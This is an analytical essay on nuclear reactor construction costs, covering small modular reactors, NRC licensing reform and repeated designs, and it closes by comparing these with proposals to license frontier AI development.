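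Chinese regulators also seem to have been willing to delay projects. Spangler and colleagues say that rigorous reviews and new safety requirements after Fukushima significantly delayed the first AP1000s. They also blame the reactor coolant pumps, which needed extensive redesign and retesting. According to Nuclear Engineering International, new pumps for Sanmen did not arrive until late 2014, more than five years after construction began. A regulator that approved whatever the builders proposed would probably not have let these projects run to nine years. Taishan 1 restarted only after the Chinese safety authority had inspected it. The AP1000s have since run very reliably. Shirvan reports that they have the highest output relative to capacity in the Chinese fleet, but this is weak evidence about the risk of a rare accident.

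Apart from the aircraft protection, the Chinese AP1000s and EPRs have largely the same safety systems as their Western counterparts, so missing equipment cannot explain much of the cost gap. If regulation explains a large part of it, the cause must be how much proof regulators demand, how many inspections they make and how quickly they approve changes. In the United States, these costs appear mainly as engineering, supervision and lost working hours. China has published no comparable breakdown for Sanmen or Taishan.

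## Small reactors, licensing reform and repeated designs as tests

If large units made nuclear power expensive, smaller ones should help. Lighter rules should help if regulation was the cause, and exact copies should help if custom designs were. Utilities and governments are now trying all three remedies, sometimes on the same plant. Almost all the costs they have published are budgets or forecasts. The median reactor in Gilbert and colleagues' sample went 65 percent over budget, so a low estimate is weak evidence that a remedy works.

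### How many small reactors would it take?

A small modular reactor has a capacity of up to about 300 megawatts. Its vendor hopes to make most of it in a factory and sell many copies. If large units caused the rise in costs, small reactors should get cheaper as a vendor builds more of them, and faster than large ones do. The first may well be expensive, because a small plant gives up economies of scale. But if a vendor built ten of one design and the tenth cost as much as the first, that would be evidence against the size explanation.

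The learning curve and the scale exponent together show how many units a vendor needs to make up for that loss. Suppose a large reactor has R times the capacity of a small one. With a scale exponent of n, the first small reactor costs R^(1−n) times as much per kilowatt as the large one. By the Nth unit, learning has divided the small reactor's cost by N^b, where b is the exponent of the learning curve. The two costs are equal when N^b = R^(1−n), which gives:

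N = R^((1−n)/b)

The table compares a 300-megawatt reactor with a 1,200-megawatt one, so R is 4. Engineering estimates typically use an exponent of 0.5. Phung's example of a whole plant, in which financing made up half the total cost, had an exponent of 0.76.

| Learning rate | Units needed if n = 0.5 (first small unit costs 2.0 times as much per kW) | Units needed if n = 0.76 (1.4 times as much) |
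|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 11,700 | 90 |
| 10% | 96 | 9 |
| 15% | 20 | 5 |
| 20% | 9 | 3 |

Published nuclear learning rates go up to about 10 percent. At that rate, the 9th or the 96th small reactor would be the first to match the large reactor's cost, depending on the scaling exponent. In the 96-unit case, the average cost of the whole series would not match it until the vendor had built roughly 275.

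These figures assume that large reactors never get cheaper. If both kinds have the same learning rate and an industry builds the same total capacity of each, it builds four times as many small reactors, which is two extra doublings however big the program is. Those doublings make up for the lost economies of scale only if b is at least 1 − n. That requires a learning rate of 29 percent if n is 0.5, or 15 percent if n is 0.76. The case for small reactors therefore depends on their having a higher learning rate than large ones, as well as on building more of them. With learning rates of 15 percent for small reactors and 5 percent for large ones, and n at 0.5, costs would be equal after about 40 small reactors or 10 large ones.

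In 2024, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory reviewed published estimates and put the overnight cost of a small reactor at about $8,000 per kilowatt in their middle case, compared with about $5,750 for a large one. The small reactor costs 39 percent more per kilowatt, which is close to the penalty in the table's last column. But these are estimates for future plants, and the figure for large reactors is well under half of what Vogtle cost.

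### Small reactors so far

The best-known American small-reactor project ended before construction. NuScale, an Oregon company, was to supply the reactors for a plant that a Utah-based group of municipal utilities planned to build at Idaho National Laboratory. In January 2023 the group raised its cost estimate for the 462-megawatt plant from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. The target price of electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after a federal subsidy. The group blamed the increase mainly on more expensive materials and higher interest rates. Too few of its members signed up to buy the power, and the group and NuScale canceled the project that November.

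The cancellation doesn't show whether building the same design repeatedly lowers costs, because nobody built a first unit. But NuScale had already responded to cost pressure much as EDF did in the 1970s. It raised the capacity of each reactor from 50 megawatts to 77, and the utilities cut the number they planned to buy from twelve to six.

The best current test is at Darlington in Ontario, where the publicly owned utility Ontario Power Generation (OPG) is building the first of four planned BWRX-300s. GE Vernova Hitachi derived this 300-megawatt reactor from a larger design. In May 2025 the province approved a budget of C$20.9 billion for all four. The first unit accounted for C$7.7 billion, including C$1.6 billion for infrastructure that all four will share, according to the energy news site Joule Post (2026).

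That leaves C$13.2 billion for the other three, or C$4.4 billion each, compared with C$6.1 billion for the first, excluding shared infrastructure. That drop implies a learning rate of nearly 20 percent, about twice the top of the published range. At 10 percent, the four units would cost C$23.3 billion, which is C$2.4 billion over budget even if the first unit met its budget. Some of the assumed drop may reflect design work that OPG pays for only once, which makes later units cheaper than the first but won't keep lowering costs from one unit to the next.

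In November 2026 OPG said it no longer expected to finish the first unit for C$7.7 billion or to start running it commercially in October 2030 (World Nuclear News, *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit*, 2026). OPG attributed this to GE Vernova Hitachi's unfinished engineering, which was affecting construction and suppliers. The vendor replied that procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks had also contributed. In *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR is Behind Schedule* (2026), Keefer infers that detailed design is falling behind construction and causing rework, and adds that several senior engineers have left.

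The AP1000 projects had the same problem at nearly four times the size, so a smaller reactor evidently does not stop a builder from starting before the drawings are ready. Small size has not made the first unit cheap either. At World Nuclear News's exchange rates, Darlington's original budget was about US$18,000 per kilowatt for the first unit and US$12,500 on average for all four. Vogtle's final project cost was US$15,900 per kilowatt. Joule Post calculates that Darlington's power would cost 13 to 19 US cents per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the investment bank Lazard's range of 14 to 22 cents for new large reactors and roughly double the cost of new solar or wind. Joule Post's figure is probably too low because it uses the published budget.

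The project also shows how hard it may be to move the work into a factory. The reactor building sits in a shaft 35 meters deep, and Ontario has arranged for 80 percent of the spending to go to companies in the province. Developers also plan BWRX-300s in Poland, Britain and Tennessee. If governments there want similar shares for their own firms, workers at any single factory won't get much practice.

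OPG expects to finish reassessing the first unit's cost and schedule by mid-2027, but the result will still be an estimate. The unit's final cost won't be known until some time after 2030. The costs of the later units, which are needed to test the size explanation, probably won't be known before the mid-2030s.

China and Russia have finished small reactors, but neither country has published costs for a series of repeated plants. In China's 210-megawatt HTR-PM, two gas-cooled reactors drive one turbine. It entered commercial operation in 2023, eleven years after construction began and about six years late. Its planned successor uses six similar reactors to drive one turbine of about 600 megawatts, so the builders would repeat the reactor but make the rest of the plant bigger. China also began building a 125-megawatt water-cooled reactor, Linglong One, in 2021, but one unit is not enough to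 tell whether repetition lowers costs.

Russia's floating plant, the Akademik Lomonosov, has two 35-megawatt reactors. It took about 13 years to build instead of three, and its estimated cost roughly quadrupled before adjusting for inflation. Russia has since made about ten RITM-200 reactors for icebreakers. This production run of one small design could be the best evidence anywhere, but there is no public record of what each reactor cost.

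### What reform has changed

If rules are the main cause of high costs, a plant built under lighter rules should cost much less and need fewer hours of engineering, inspection and rework than an otherwise similar plant built under the old ones. If reform shortens reviews but plants still cost as much, the regulatory explanation fails the test, at least for the rules that changed.

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with support from both parties. It capped some NRC fees for applicants and told the agency to work more efficiently. Industry speakers at a workshop that the National Academies summarized in *Pathways for New Nuclear Development* (2025) said the act had mostly accelerated changes already under way. They were unenthusiastic about the draft Part 53, the new optional licensing route. Peter Hastings of the reactor developer Kairos Power said the company would rather use the older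 rules.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, went much further. It directed the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months, to decide on new reactors within fixed deadlines, and to set stricter limits on when it can order design changes during construction. To enforce the deadlines, the order required caps on the hourly fees the agency can recover from applicants, according to Power Magazine.

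In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on course to meet the order's November 23 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The NRC (2026) reported that it had finished 5 of 27 planned rules by May. One of the five put conditional expiry dates on old requirements, including parts of the aircraft-impact rule that had forced Westinghouse to redesign the AP1000's shield building.

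Several procedural changes followed in the autumn. One rule lets applicants use test data from reactors that the Energy or War departments sponsored. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reproduces the agency's announcement, calls it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. A second rule aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year, partly by starting them while staff are still reviewing the application. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) says the rule does not change the standards an applicant must meet. In November the NRC also told its independent committee of safety experts to concentrate on new designs and other significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*,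 2026).

The changes most likely to affect construction costs are in the 553-page proposal of July 2026. In July the NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to consider the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. Patel describes three parts that address problems seen at Vogtle:

- Builders could depart from some details of a certified design without first getting an exemption. The NRC acknowledged that some of the changes for which Vogtle's owner had to seek approval may not have mattered to safety.
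- The agency could no longer order a change to a certified design just to make plants more standardized.
- An optional new set of quality-assurance rules would match the amount of checking to a component's importance for safety, and would reduce the NRC's oversight of suppliers.

The proposal would also extend the maximum term of a license to manufacture reactors in a factory from 15 years to 40, although the NRC has never issued such a license. A separate proposal would drop ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, and rely on numerical limits.

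One part of the package might raise costs, because it would let companies start more work before they have a construction permit and let the NRC accept less detail in some permit applications. An earlier start saves money only if the design is ready, and builders at Vogtle, V.C. Summer and Darlington got into trouble because they started construction before the design was complete.

### Faster reviews and cheaper plants

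Reviews have become faster. In September 2026 the NRC gave the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, a permit to build a BWRX-300 at Clinch River. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that the review took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled. That equals Benson's average for permits issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and is less than half the 33-month average for applications filed afterwards. Canary Media's *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction* reports that the NRC has also issued construction permits to TerraPower, for a plant in Wyoming, and to X-energy, for reactors that would supply a Dow chemical plant.

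None of this shows that plants have become cheaper. TVA has its permit but no construction date, and it is still negotiating with partners over who will pay for the risks of a new design. It will also need a separate operating license, and in the 1970s reviews lengthened most at that stage.

A shorter review saves less than some advocates suggest. The policy analyst Pielke calculates that each extra year of review before construction adds $700 million to a $10 billion project, assuming that capital costs 7 percent a year. That figure would be right if the owner had already spent the $10 billion. An owner who had spent $500 million on design and site work would lose about $35 million for each year of delay.

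Larger savings would have to come from how crews and engineers work. Pielke cites a 2010 NRC staff study which estimated that construction costs 15 to 25 percent more under the existing quality-assurance rules than under a risk-based alternative. If that is right, the alternative would cut construction costs by 13 to 20 percent, or about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt at Vogtle's overnight cost. Shirvan estimated that Vogtle's license amendments added $1,600 per kilowatt. The two amounts probably overlap, but even if they did not, removing both would lower the cost by at most 31 percent, and the plant would still cost more than three times as much as Sanmen.

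The NRC's own estimate is far smaller. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the July proposal could save the agency and the whole industry up to $1.86 billion, about 5 percent of the roughly $35 billion that Vogtle cost. Such estimates can miss savings from avoided rework, but this one does not support the idea that the package alone would greatly reduce the cost of a plant.

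Comparing Clinch River with Darlington could eventually help test the effect of licensing reform, because the two plants would use the same reactor under different regulators. If TVA's plant cost much less than OPG's first unit, the reason could be reform, experience from Darlington, or both. Counting the hours each project spent on inspections, paperwork and changes would best help separate these effects. The plants planned by TerraPower and X-energy are less useful as tests because the United States has no earlier commercial plants of the same designs.

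### The case against reform

Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argued in November 2025 that the United States was weakening nuclear safety to supply power for AI. They object to abandoning ALARA and the linear no-threshold model without well-tested replacements. They also say the executive order makes the NRC less independent, and that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they invest in the firms whose reactors they want approved quickly.

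They also criticize plans to have language models draft licensing documents. In their view, engineers write a safety case partly to understand why a plant is safe and to compare possible designs. A program that produces the document faster does not give engineers that understanding, and a small mistake could have serious consequences. They count 62 small reactor designs still in development and only five small reactors in operation after decades of work, and they doubt that such plants can be built in time to meet AI companies' demand.

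Their argument is mainly about safety and does not show that the old rules were cheap. The NRC has since proposed a replacement for ALARA that keeps the existing dose limits. This partly answers the objection that there was no alternative, but not the objection that nobody has tested one. NRC officials deny that they are lowering safety. At the National Academies workshop, Michael King of the NRC said the changes had not compromised the agency's independence. Timothy Judson of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an antinuclear group, objected to treating the agency as a client of the industry instead of a representative of the public.

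The objection also matters for cost. If a reformed plant is cheaper because it is less safe, the saving does not show that the old rules were wasteful. A serious accident could also lead to stricter rules while other plants are half built, as Three Mile Island did. Pielke, who favors reform, worries that a later administration could undo the limits on design changes because Congress has not written them into law. A reactor can easily take longer to build than a president's two terms. A company that starts one under rules it doesn't expect to last faces the kind of uncertainty that made American plants expensive in the 1970s.

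### Building the same reactor again

If custom design made reactors more expensive, exact copies should get cheaper when the same team builds them. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's results suggest a saving of 8 to 15 percent on the second unit. The explanation would be wrong if teams built a fixed design several times under stable rules and saved nothing.

Sizewell C, on England's east coast, comes closest to that description in Europe. It will have two EPRs copied from Hinkley Point C, with largely the same designers and suppliers and the same regulator. When the British government approved the investment in July 2025, it put the construction cost at £38 billion in 2024 prices. The latest estimate for Hinkley, £35 billion in 2015 prices, is about £47 billion in 2024 prices. Sizewell C should therefore cost about 19 percent less than Hinkley, a somewhat larger saving than predicted.

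That compares a budget with a forecast, since neither plant is finished, and Sizewell C is not due to be complete until the later 2030s. An overrun of 24 percent there would eliminate the saving. Even the final cost would need adjusting, because the site needs different foundations and sea defenses.

France plans six EPR2s, in pairs at Penly, Gravelines and Bugey. The EPR2 is a simplified EPR with a single containment wall, so the first pair will be a new design and only the later pairs will be copies. EDF's estimate for all six rose from €51.7 billion in 2022 to €72.8 billion in December 2025, both in 2020 prices. EDF had not started building any of them, so this 41 percent increase is not evidence against repeating a design, but it does show how unreliable the early estimate was. EDF aims to start the first reactor in 2038. The proper test of repetition is to compare the cost of the first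 pair with that of the third, which will not be possible until the 2040s.

China may provide an answer sooner. In 2022 it began building more reactors at Sanmen and Haiyang, next to its first AP1000s, using a domestic version of the same design. The first new ones are due in 2027. If they take five years to build instead of the nine the first AP1000s took, repetition will be one likely reason, along with a mature supply chain. Their costs will be harder to interpret unless the owners publish audited accounts.

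The US government and Westinghouse's owners announced a partnership in October 2025 to build at least $80 billion worth of new Westinghouse reactors. Santee Cooper, the South Carolina utility that owns the two abandoned AP1000s at V.C. Summer, has chosen the investment firm Brookfield to try to complete them. Pielke cites an Energy Information Administration projection of $7,821 per kilowatt, in 2023 dollars, for the overnight cost of a new large light-water reactor, which is about half of Vogtle's cost.

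Ordinary learning would be too slow to produce that saving. If each doubling of experience cuts costs by 8 percent, halving them takes about eight doublings, which means building about 500 reactors, starting from the two at Vogtle. The projection can be right only if most of Vogtle's excess cost came from problems that a second project could avoid, such as the unfinished design and the inexperienced workforce.

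The next American AP1000 will probably cost less than Vogtle for that reason, but it will be a poor test of any single explanation because its builders will have a complete design, some experienced suppliers and lighter rules at the same time. The two plants after it will be more informative if the same firms build them and the NRC doesn't change the new rules. A further fall in cost would then be good evidence that repetition makes plants cheaper. If the first plant were cheaper than Vogtle and the next two were not, the saving would have come from avoiding Vogtle's mistakes or from the new rules, and analysts would need the builders' records of hours worked and license amendments to tell which.

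## Whether licensing itself makes units larger and fewer

Licensing may give utilities a reason to build fewer, larger reactors. If approval costs about the same whatever a reactor's capacity, a larger reactor spreads that cost over more kilowatts. Some of the cost that analysts attribute to size would then come from regulation.

### A fixed cost for each approval

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that the average cost of a reactor per kilowatt is:

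cost per kW = F/S + a + b·S

Here F is the cost of getting approval, S is the reactor's size in kilowatts, and a is the part of the cost per kilowatt that does not depend on size. The last term is a penalty for the complexity of large units. As the reactor gets bigger, F/S falls and b·S rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

cheapest size = √(F/b)

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula. In it, b is $0.0004 per kilowatt for each kilowatt of size, so a 500-megawatt reactor has a complexity penalty of $200 per kilowatt.

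| Cost of one approval | Identical units it covers | Cheapest size | Approval cost per kW | Complexity penalty per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 | 500 MW | $200 | $200 |
| $400 million | 1 | 1,000 MW | $400 | $400 |
| $400 million | 4 | 500 MW | $200 | $200 |

When approval becomes four times as expensive, the cheapest unit size doubles. A utility that needs 2,000 megawatts would then build two large reactors instead of four small ones. But the incentive to build larger units is fairly weak. With approval at $400 million, a utility that stayed with 500-megawatt units would pay only $200 more per kilowatt than one that switched to 1,000-megawatt units, or less than 5 percent of the cost of a $4,500-per-kilowatt plant.

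In the last row, one approval covers four identical units, so each unit bears a quarter of the cost and the cheapest size falls back to 500 megawatts. Approving each project separately therefore favors large units, whereas vendors gain from building copies if a design needs approval only once. Approval costs favor neither large nor small units if a vendor expects to sell a fixed total capacity under one approval, because the approval cost per kilowatt is F divided by that total, whether the vendor sells a few large reactors or many small ones.

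Only costs that stay the same as a reactor grows push builders towards larger units. Quality checks, rework and the interest on a half-built plant mostly rise with the amount of work, so they belong in a or b. If rules made complexity more expensive and quadrupled b, the cheapest size at an approval cost of $400 million would fall from 1,000 megawatts to 500. Strict regulation could therefore favor small reactors. Other fixed costs, such as preparing a site or staffing a control room, favor large reactors even without a regulator.

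### What approvals cost

The NRC charges applicants for its staff's time. According to the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025), its six completed design certifications took an average of 179,395 staff hours, ranging from 108,000 to 257,104. At the agency's quoted rate of $317 an hour, the average comes to about $57 million. Combined licenses for eight sites averaged 89,261 hours and $5 million in contractors' fees, or about $33 million each.

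A plant that paid for both reviews by itself would therefore owe about $90 million, or a quarter of 1 percent of Vogtle's $35 billion cost. Pielke gives a similar range of $50 million to $100 million for a combined license alone. The applicant accounts for part of the variation. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) warns that incomplete or inadequate information raises the bill, because staff must spend more time getting the data they need.

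The applicant's own work costs far more than the fees. NuScale said in 2020 that it had spent over $500 million and more than 2 million hours of labor preparing the information for its design certification, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. Those hours are about 11 times what the NRC spends on an average certification. Global Construction Review reports that the application ran to more than 12,000 pages, with 2 million pages of supporting information.

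The $500 million is about 5 percent of the $9.3 billion estimated cost of NuScale's canceled Utah project. It overstates the cost of licensing, because a vendor needs much of the same engineering and testing anyway to design a working reactor. But it is a reasonable upper estimate of what a vendor spends before it can sell an approved design.

The figures in the next table are for a hypothetical vendor that spends as much as NuScale did, whatever the size of its reactor, and pays average NRC fees. Each site also needs its own combined license. The last column compares the result with the Idaho National Laboratory estimates given earlier, $8,000 per kilowatt for a small reactor and $5,750 for a large one.

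| What the vendor sells | Design approval per kW | Site license per kW | Total as a share of overnight cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 300 MW reactor | $1,860 | $110 | 25% |
| Ten 300 MW reactors at separate sites | $190 | $110 | 4% |
| One 2,200 MW plant with two reactors | $250 | $15 | 5% |

Approval is a serious expense for a vendor that sells a single small reactor. If the vendor sells ten, approval makes up about the same share of total cost as it does for one large plant, but the vendor has to raise the money before it knows whether there will be ten buyers. Approval costs are therefore an obstacle to trying out small designs, but they explain little of the cost of large plants or of small ones built in numbers. According to Fortune (2023), NuScale's was the seventh reactor design cleared for use in the United States, and the other six were all large light-water reactors.

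Design certification removes less of the repeated cost than one might expect. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets maximum charges for applications that the agency accepts from October 1, 2026:

- Up to $33.6 million to certify a new design.
- Up to $30.1 million for a combined license with no earlier approvals.
- Up to $21.0 million for a combined license that cites a certified design.

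Licensing a copy of a certified design can therefore still cost 70 percent as much as licensing a custom plant. If every review reached its maximum charge, certification would save $9.1 million in fees on each plant and would pay for itself only with the fourth plant. The vendor saves more by not having to repeat its own work. Developers of advanced reactors pay review fees of $154 an hour instead of the standard $337, and their maximum charges are about half as high.

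The NRC's annual fees are a clearer example of the fixed-cost problem. The owner of a large operating reactor pays $5.55 million a year, whatever the reactor's size. That is about $5 per kilowatt for an 1,100-megawatt reactor, but it would be $72 per kilowatt for one of NuScale's 77-megawatt modules. In 2016 the NRC created a variable fee for small light-water reactors, and in 2023 it extended this to other small reactors and added a lower minimum fee for the smallest. The NRC can also count several modules as one unit when it sets the fee. No small reactor is operating in the United States yet, so no owner has paid the variable fee, but the change removed a charge that would have strongly favored large units.

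### Reactors grew before approval became expensive

If licensing had made reactors large, their size should have increased most after licensing became expensive. The Atomic Energy Commission (1973) reported that the design capacity of new plants rose from about 600 megawatts in 1965 to slightly over 1,300 in 1973. The first plants of about 1,100 megawatts were starting up by 1973. Even the fastest American reactors took about five years to build, so utilities must have chosen the size of these plants by about 1968.

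Roughly 500 of the 700 megawatts of growth therefore came within about three years. That was before the first regulatory guides and the Calvert Cliffs ruling, when construction-permit reviews averaged only 14 months. Expected economies of scale explain the growth better than licensing does, especially since coal plants had been getting bigger for decades without nuclear licensing. EDF also chose larger reactors mainly to save money.

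The American regulator, the AEC, then tried to stop the growth. On March 5, 1973, it announced a maximum size for all new plants it would accept for review. Its guide set the limit at 3,800 megawatts of heat from the reactor core, which produces roughly 1,300 megawatts of electricity, about the size of the largest plants utilities were then planning. The limit was to last until at least January 1, 1979, and the AEC promised two years' notice before it would consider anything larger.

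The Atomic Energy Commission explained that constant growth in reactor size had led to many design changes, which took its staff a long time to review and made standard designs difficult to achieve. It also wanted more experience of building and running large plants before it allowed bigger ones. In this account, larger reactors increased the burden of regulation, which is the reverse of the fixed-cost mechanism. Both can happen at once, because a utility may choose a larger unit to spread the cost of approval, and the new size may then raise more questions for the regulator and make approval more expensive.

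American reactors stopped growing at about 1,300 megawatts, while EDF built larger ones. It is hard to say how much the NRC's size limit contributed, because American utilities were soon canceling more reactors than they ordered. The NRC had already approved some larger designs case by case when it formally dropped the limit in 2007. It explained in its withdrawal notice, *Regulatory Guide* (2007), that the industry now had substantial experience with large plants and that design certification had replaced the limit as the means of encouraging standardization.

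The ceiling shows that a regulator can require approval and still limit size, which is strong evidence against the idea that licensing must always produce larger units. It does not rule out a weaker effect on later choices, when approval had become more expensive and vendors were deciding whether to develop small reactors.

### How approval freezes designs

Approving a design once has its own drawback, because a vendor that changes the design may need a new approval. The same kind of fixed cost encourages the vendor to save up improvements and submit them together.

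Suppose that each year engineers find improvements worth g dollars a year, and that each review costs R. If the vendor waits T years between reviews, it pays R/T a year for reviews. It also loses an average of g·T/2 a year because finished improvements are waiting for approval. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2R/g)

In another invented example, g is $4 million. If a review costs $8 million, the vendor should submit changes every two years. If it costs $32 million, the vendor should wait four years and submit twice as many changes each time. The NRC's new maximum charge for certifying a design that builds on an approved one is $16.8 million, about half the charge for an entirely new design. That makes smaller changes cheaper to certify, but a vendor still has a reason to group them.

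The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) foresaw this when it began to approve standard designs. *Programmatic Information for the Licensing of Standardized Nuclear Power Plants* (1974) predicted that vendors would add novel features before applying, because an approved design "will remain static for a relatively long period of time." Many of these features would need new tests or analysis, and the AEC expected some of that work to continue after preliminary approval. Its staff would therefore have to review several unproven features together, even though standard designs were partly meant to reduce the staff's work.

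The AEC planned to accept minor updates about every two years and to keep a final design approval valid for at least five years. Important safety changes could come sooner, and the AEC might require them as backfits to plants already under construction. A utility could also ask for its own changes, but the AEC might then treat its plant as custom, and the utility would lose the four to six months of staff review that the AEC expected a fully standard application to save. This gave utilities a reason to accept the vendor's design unchanged, which many had been unwilling to do.

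NuScale's experience shows how slowly an approved design can change. When the NRC cleared its 50-megawatt module in January 2023, the company had already moved on to a 77-megawatt version. It completed its application for the larger module on January 1, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*. The NRC finished reviewing that application in May 2025, more than two years later.

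French reactors also improved in steps, although EDF did not face the American licensing process. According to Grubler, EDF changed designs only when it placed a new bulk order. It began building the first series in 1971 and the next four in 1974, 1976, 1977 and 1979. The N4 followed in 1984, and construction of the first French EPR did not begin until 2007. Much of the gap between the N4 and the EPR reflected France's excess capacity. A company can therefore choose to freeze its designs so that it can repeat them, and the N4's troubles show the risk of then introducing many changes at once.

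Freezing a design is most harmful before anyone has built the reactor, as happened with the AP1000s at Vogtle. The National Academies suggest that a vendor could build its first plant under the older two-step process, which lets it correct problems during construction. It could then revise the design and have it certified for later plants. Those plants would benefit from what the builders had learned, but customers who wanted a certified design would have to wait for the first plant to be finished, which took ten years at Vogtle.

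## Whether licensing frontier AI would make its development lumpier

With AI, "lumpy" could mean that each training run is expensive, that few companies can pay for one, or that each release is a big jump from the last. (A training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.) Licensing could affect these differently. For example, it might discourage the largest runs but drive out small companies.

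### How lumpy AI already is

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Companies spent more because bigger runs produced better models. Neither the United States nor the European Union required a license during those years, so licensing did not cause the increase.

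Models of a given ability became much cheaper to train and use over the same period. Epoch AI researchers also found in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months. At that rate, and with chip prices unchanged, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $35 million a year later. In March 2025 Epoch AI reported that the price of using a model of fixed ability was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

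AI does not show the negative learning seen in reactors, because a given level of capability costs less to reach each year. Spending per training run is rising because companies keep building more capable models.

Few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States. But releases are frequent. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026. A company can make a new version by training an existing model further, so it can release new versions much more often than it starts its largest training runs. Small models also catch up quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release.

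### What governments do now and what they might approve

Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement of the standards, possibly through licensing. OpenAI also advocated licensing in that period, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Opinion then moved towards having companies write and publish their own safety frameworks.

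The United States has since come close to licensing frontier AI without passing a law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave officials no power to approve or block a release. But the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, stated that the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By October the administration was working under an unpublished framework, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, treats as licensing in practice. Releases since mid-2026 are therefore poor evidence of what companies would do without licensing.

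Three bills in Congress would go further, though none had become law as of December 4, 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The table compares the bills with the EU AI Act.

| Law or proposal | Status | What the government oversees | Does a company need approval? |
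|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version announced in November | Companies and their models, through independent verifiers | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Each release of an advanced model, through independent verifiers | Yes, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Each model before internal or external use, and the pace of development | Models must meet government standards, and the government could block release |
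| EU AI Act | In force | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | No |

Only MONITOR sets up a full licensing system. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models themselves. Its sponsors also want civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Most of the bill's other measures would start after 18 months.

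A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, although the Commission can later restrict or withdraw it.

### The cost of approval

Congress has not settled what a review would involve, so any figure for its cost is a guess. The best-known official estimates for the EU AI Act concern much smaller systems. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that an average high-risk system, which could be software for screening job applicants, cost about €170,000. It expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5 to 9 percent in total. The same share of a $1 billion training run would be roughly $50 million to $90 million. This range is probably too high for a short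 review, because paperwork and testing need not grow in proportion to computing power.

Nuclear licensing costs give another rough comparison. The NRC's average charge for certifying a reactor design, $57 million, would add about 6 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. An application as expensive as NuScale's, at $500 million, would add 50 percent. A company making such a run could cover the smaller cost more easily, but a developer with a $50 million budget could afford neither.

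This is why critics of licensing expect it to protect the largest companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to build and use the best models. OpenAI's early support for licensing fits that suspicion, although a company can benefit from a rule and also believe it is needed.

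Lawmakers can exempt small developers. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, called the Great American AI Act, covered only companies with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company that grew past the limit would eventually have to pay for reviews, but by the time it could afford a $1 billion run, a $57 million review would be a modest addition. The cost of training already keeps nearly everyone out of the frontier, so approval costs of that size should have little effect on the number of companies there. This is an inference from the relative size of the costs, since no frontier license has existed long enough for anyone to measure its effect.

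Since August 2023, companies in China have had to assess the security of many public generative AI services and register them with the government before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered more than 300 services by the end of 2024, so review before launch has not reduced the market to a few providers. But the review deals largely with political content, and most of those services did not use frontier models of their own, so China's experience is weak evidence about the effects of a demanding safety review.

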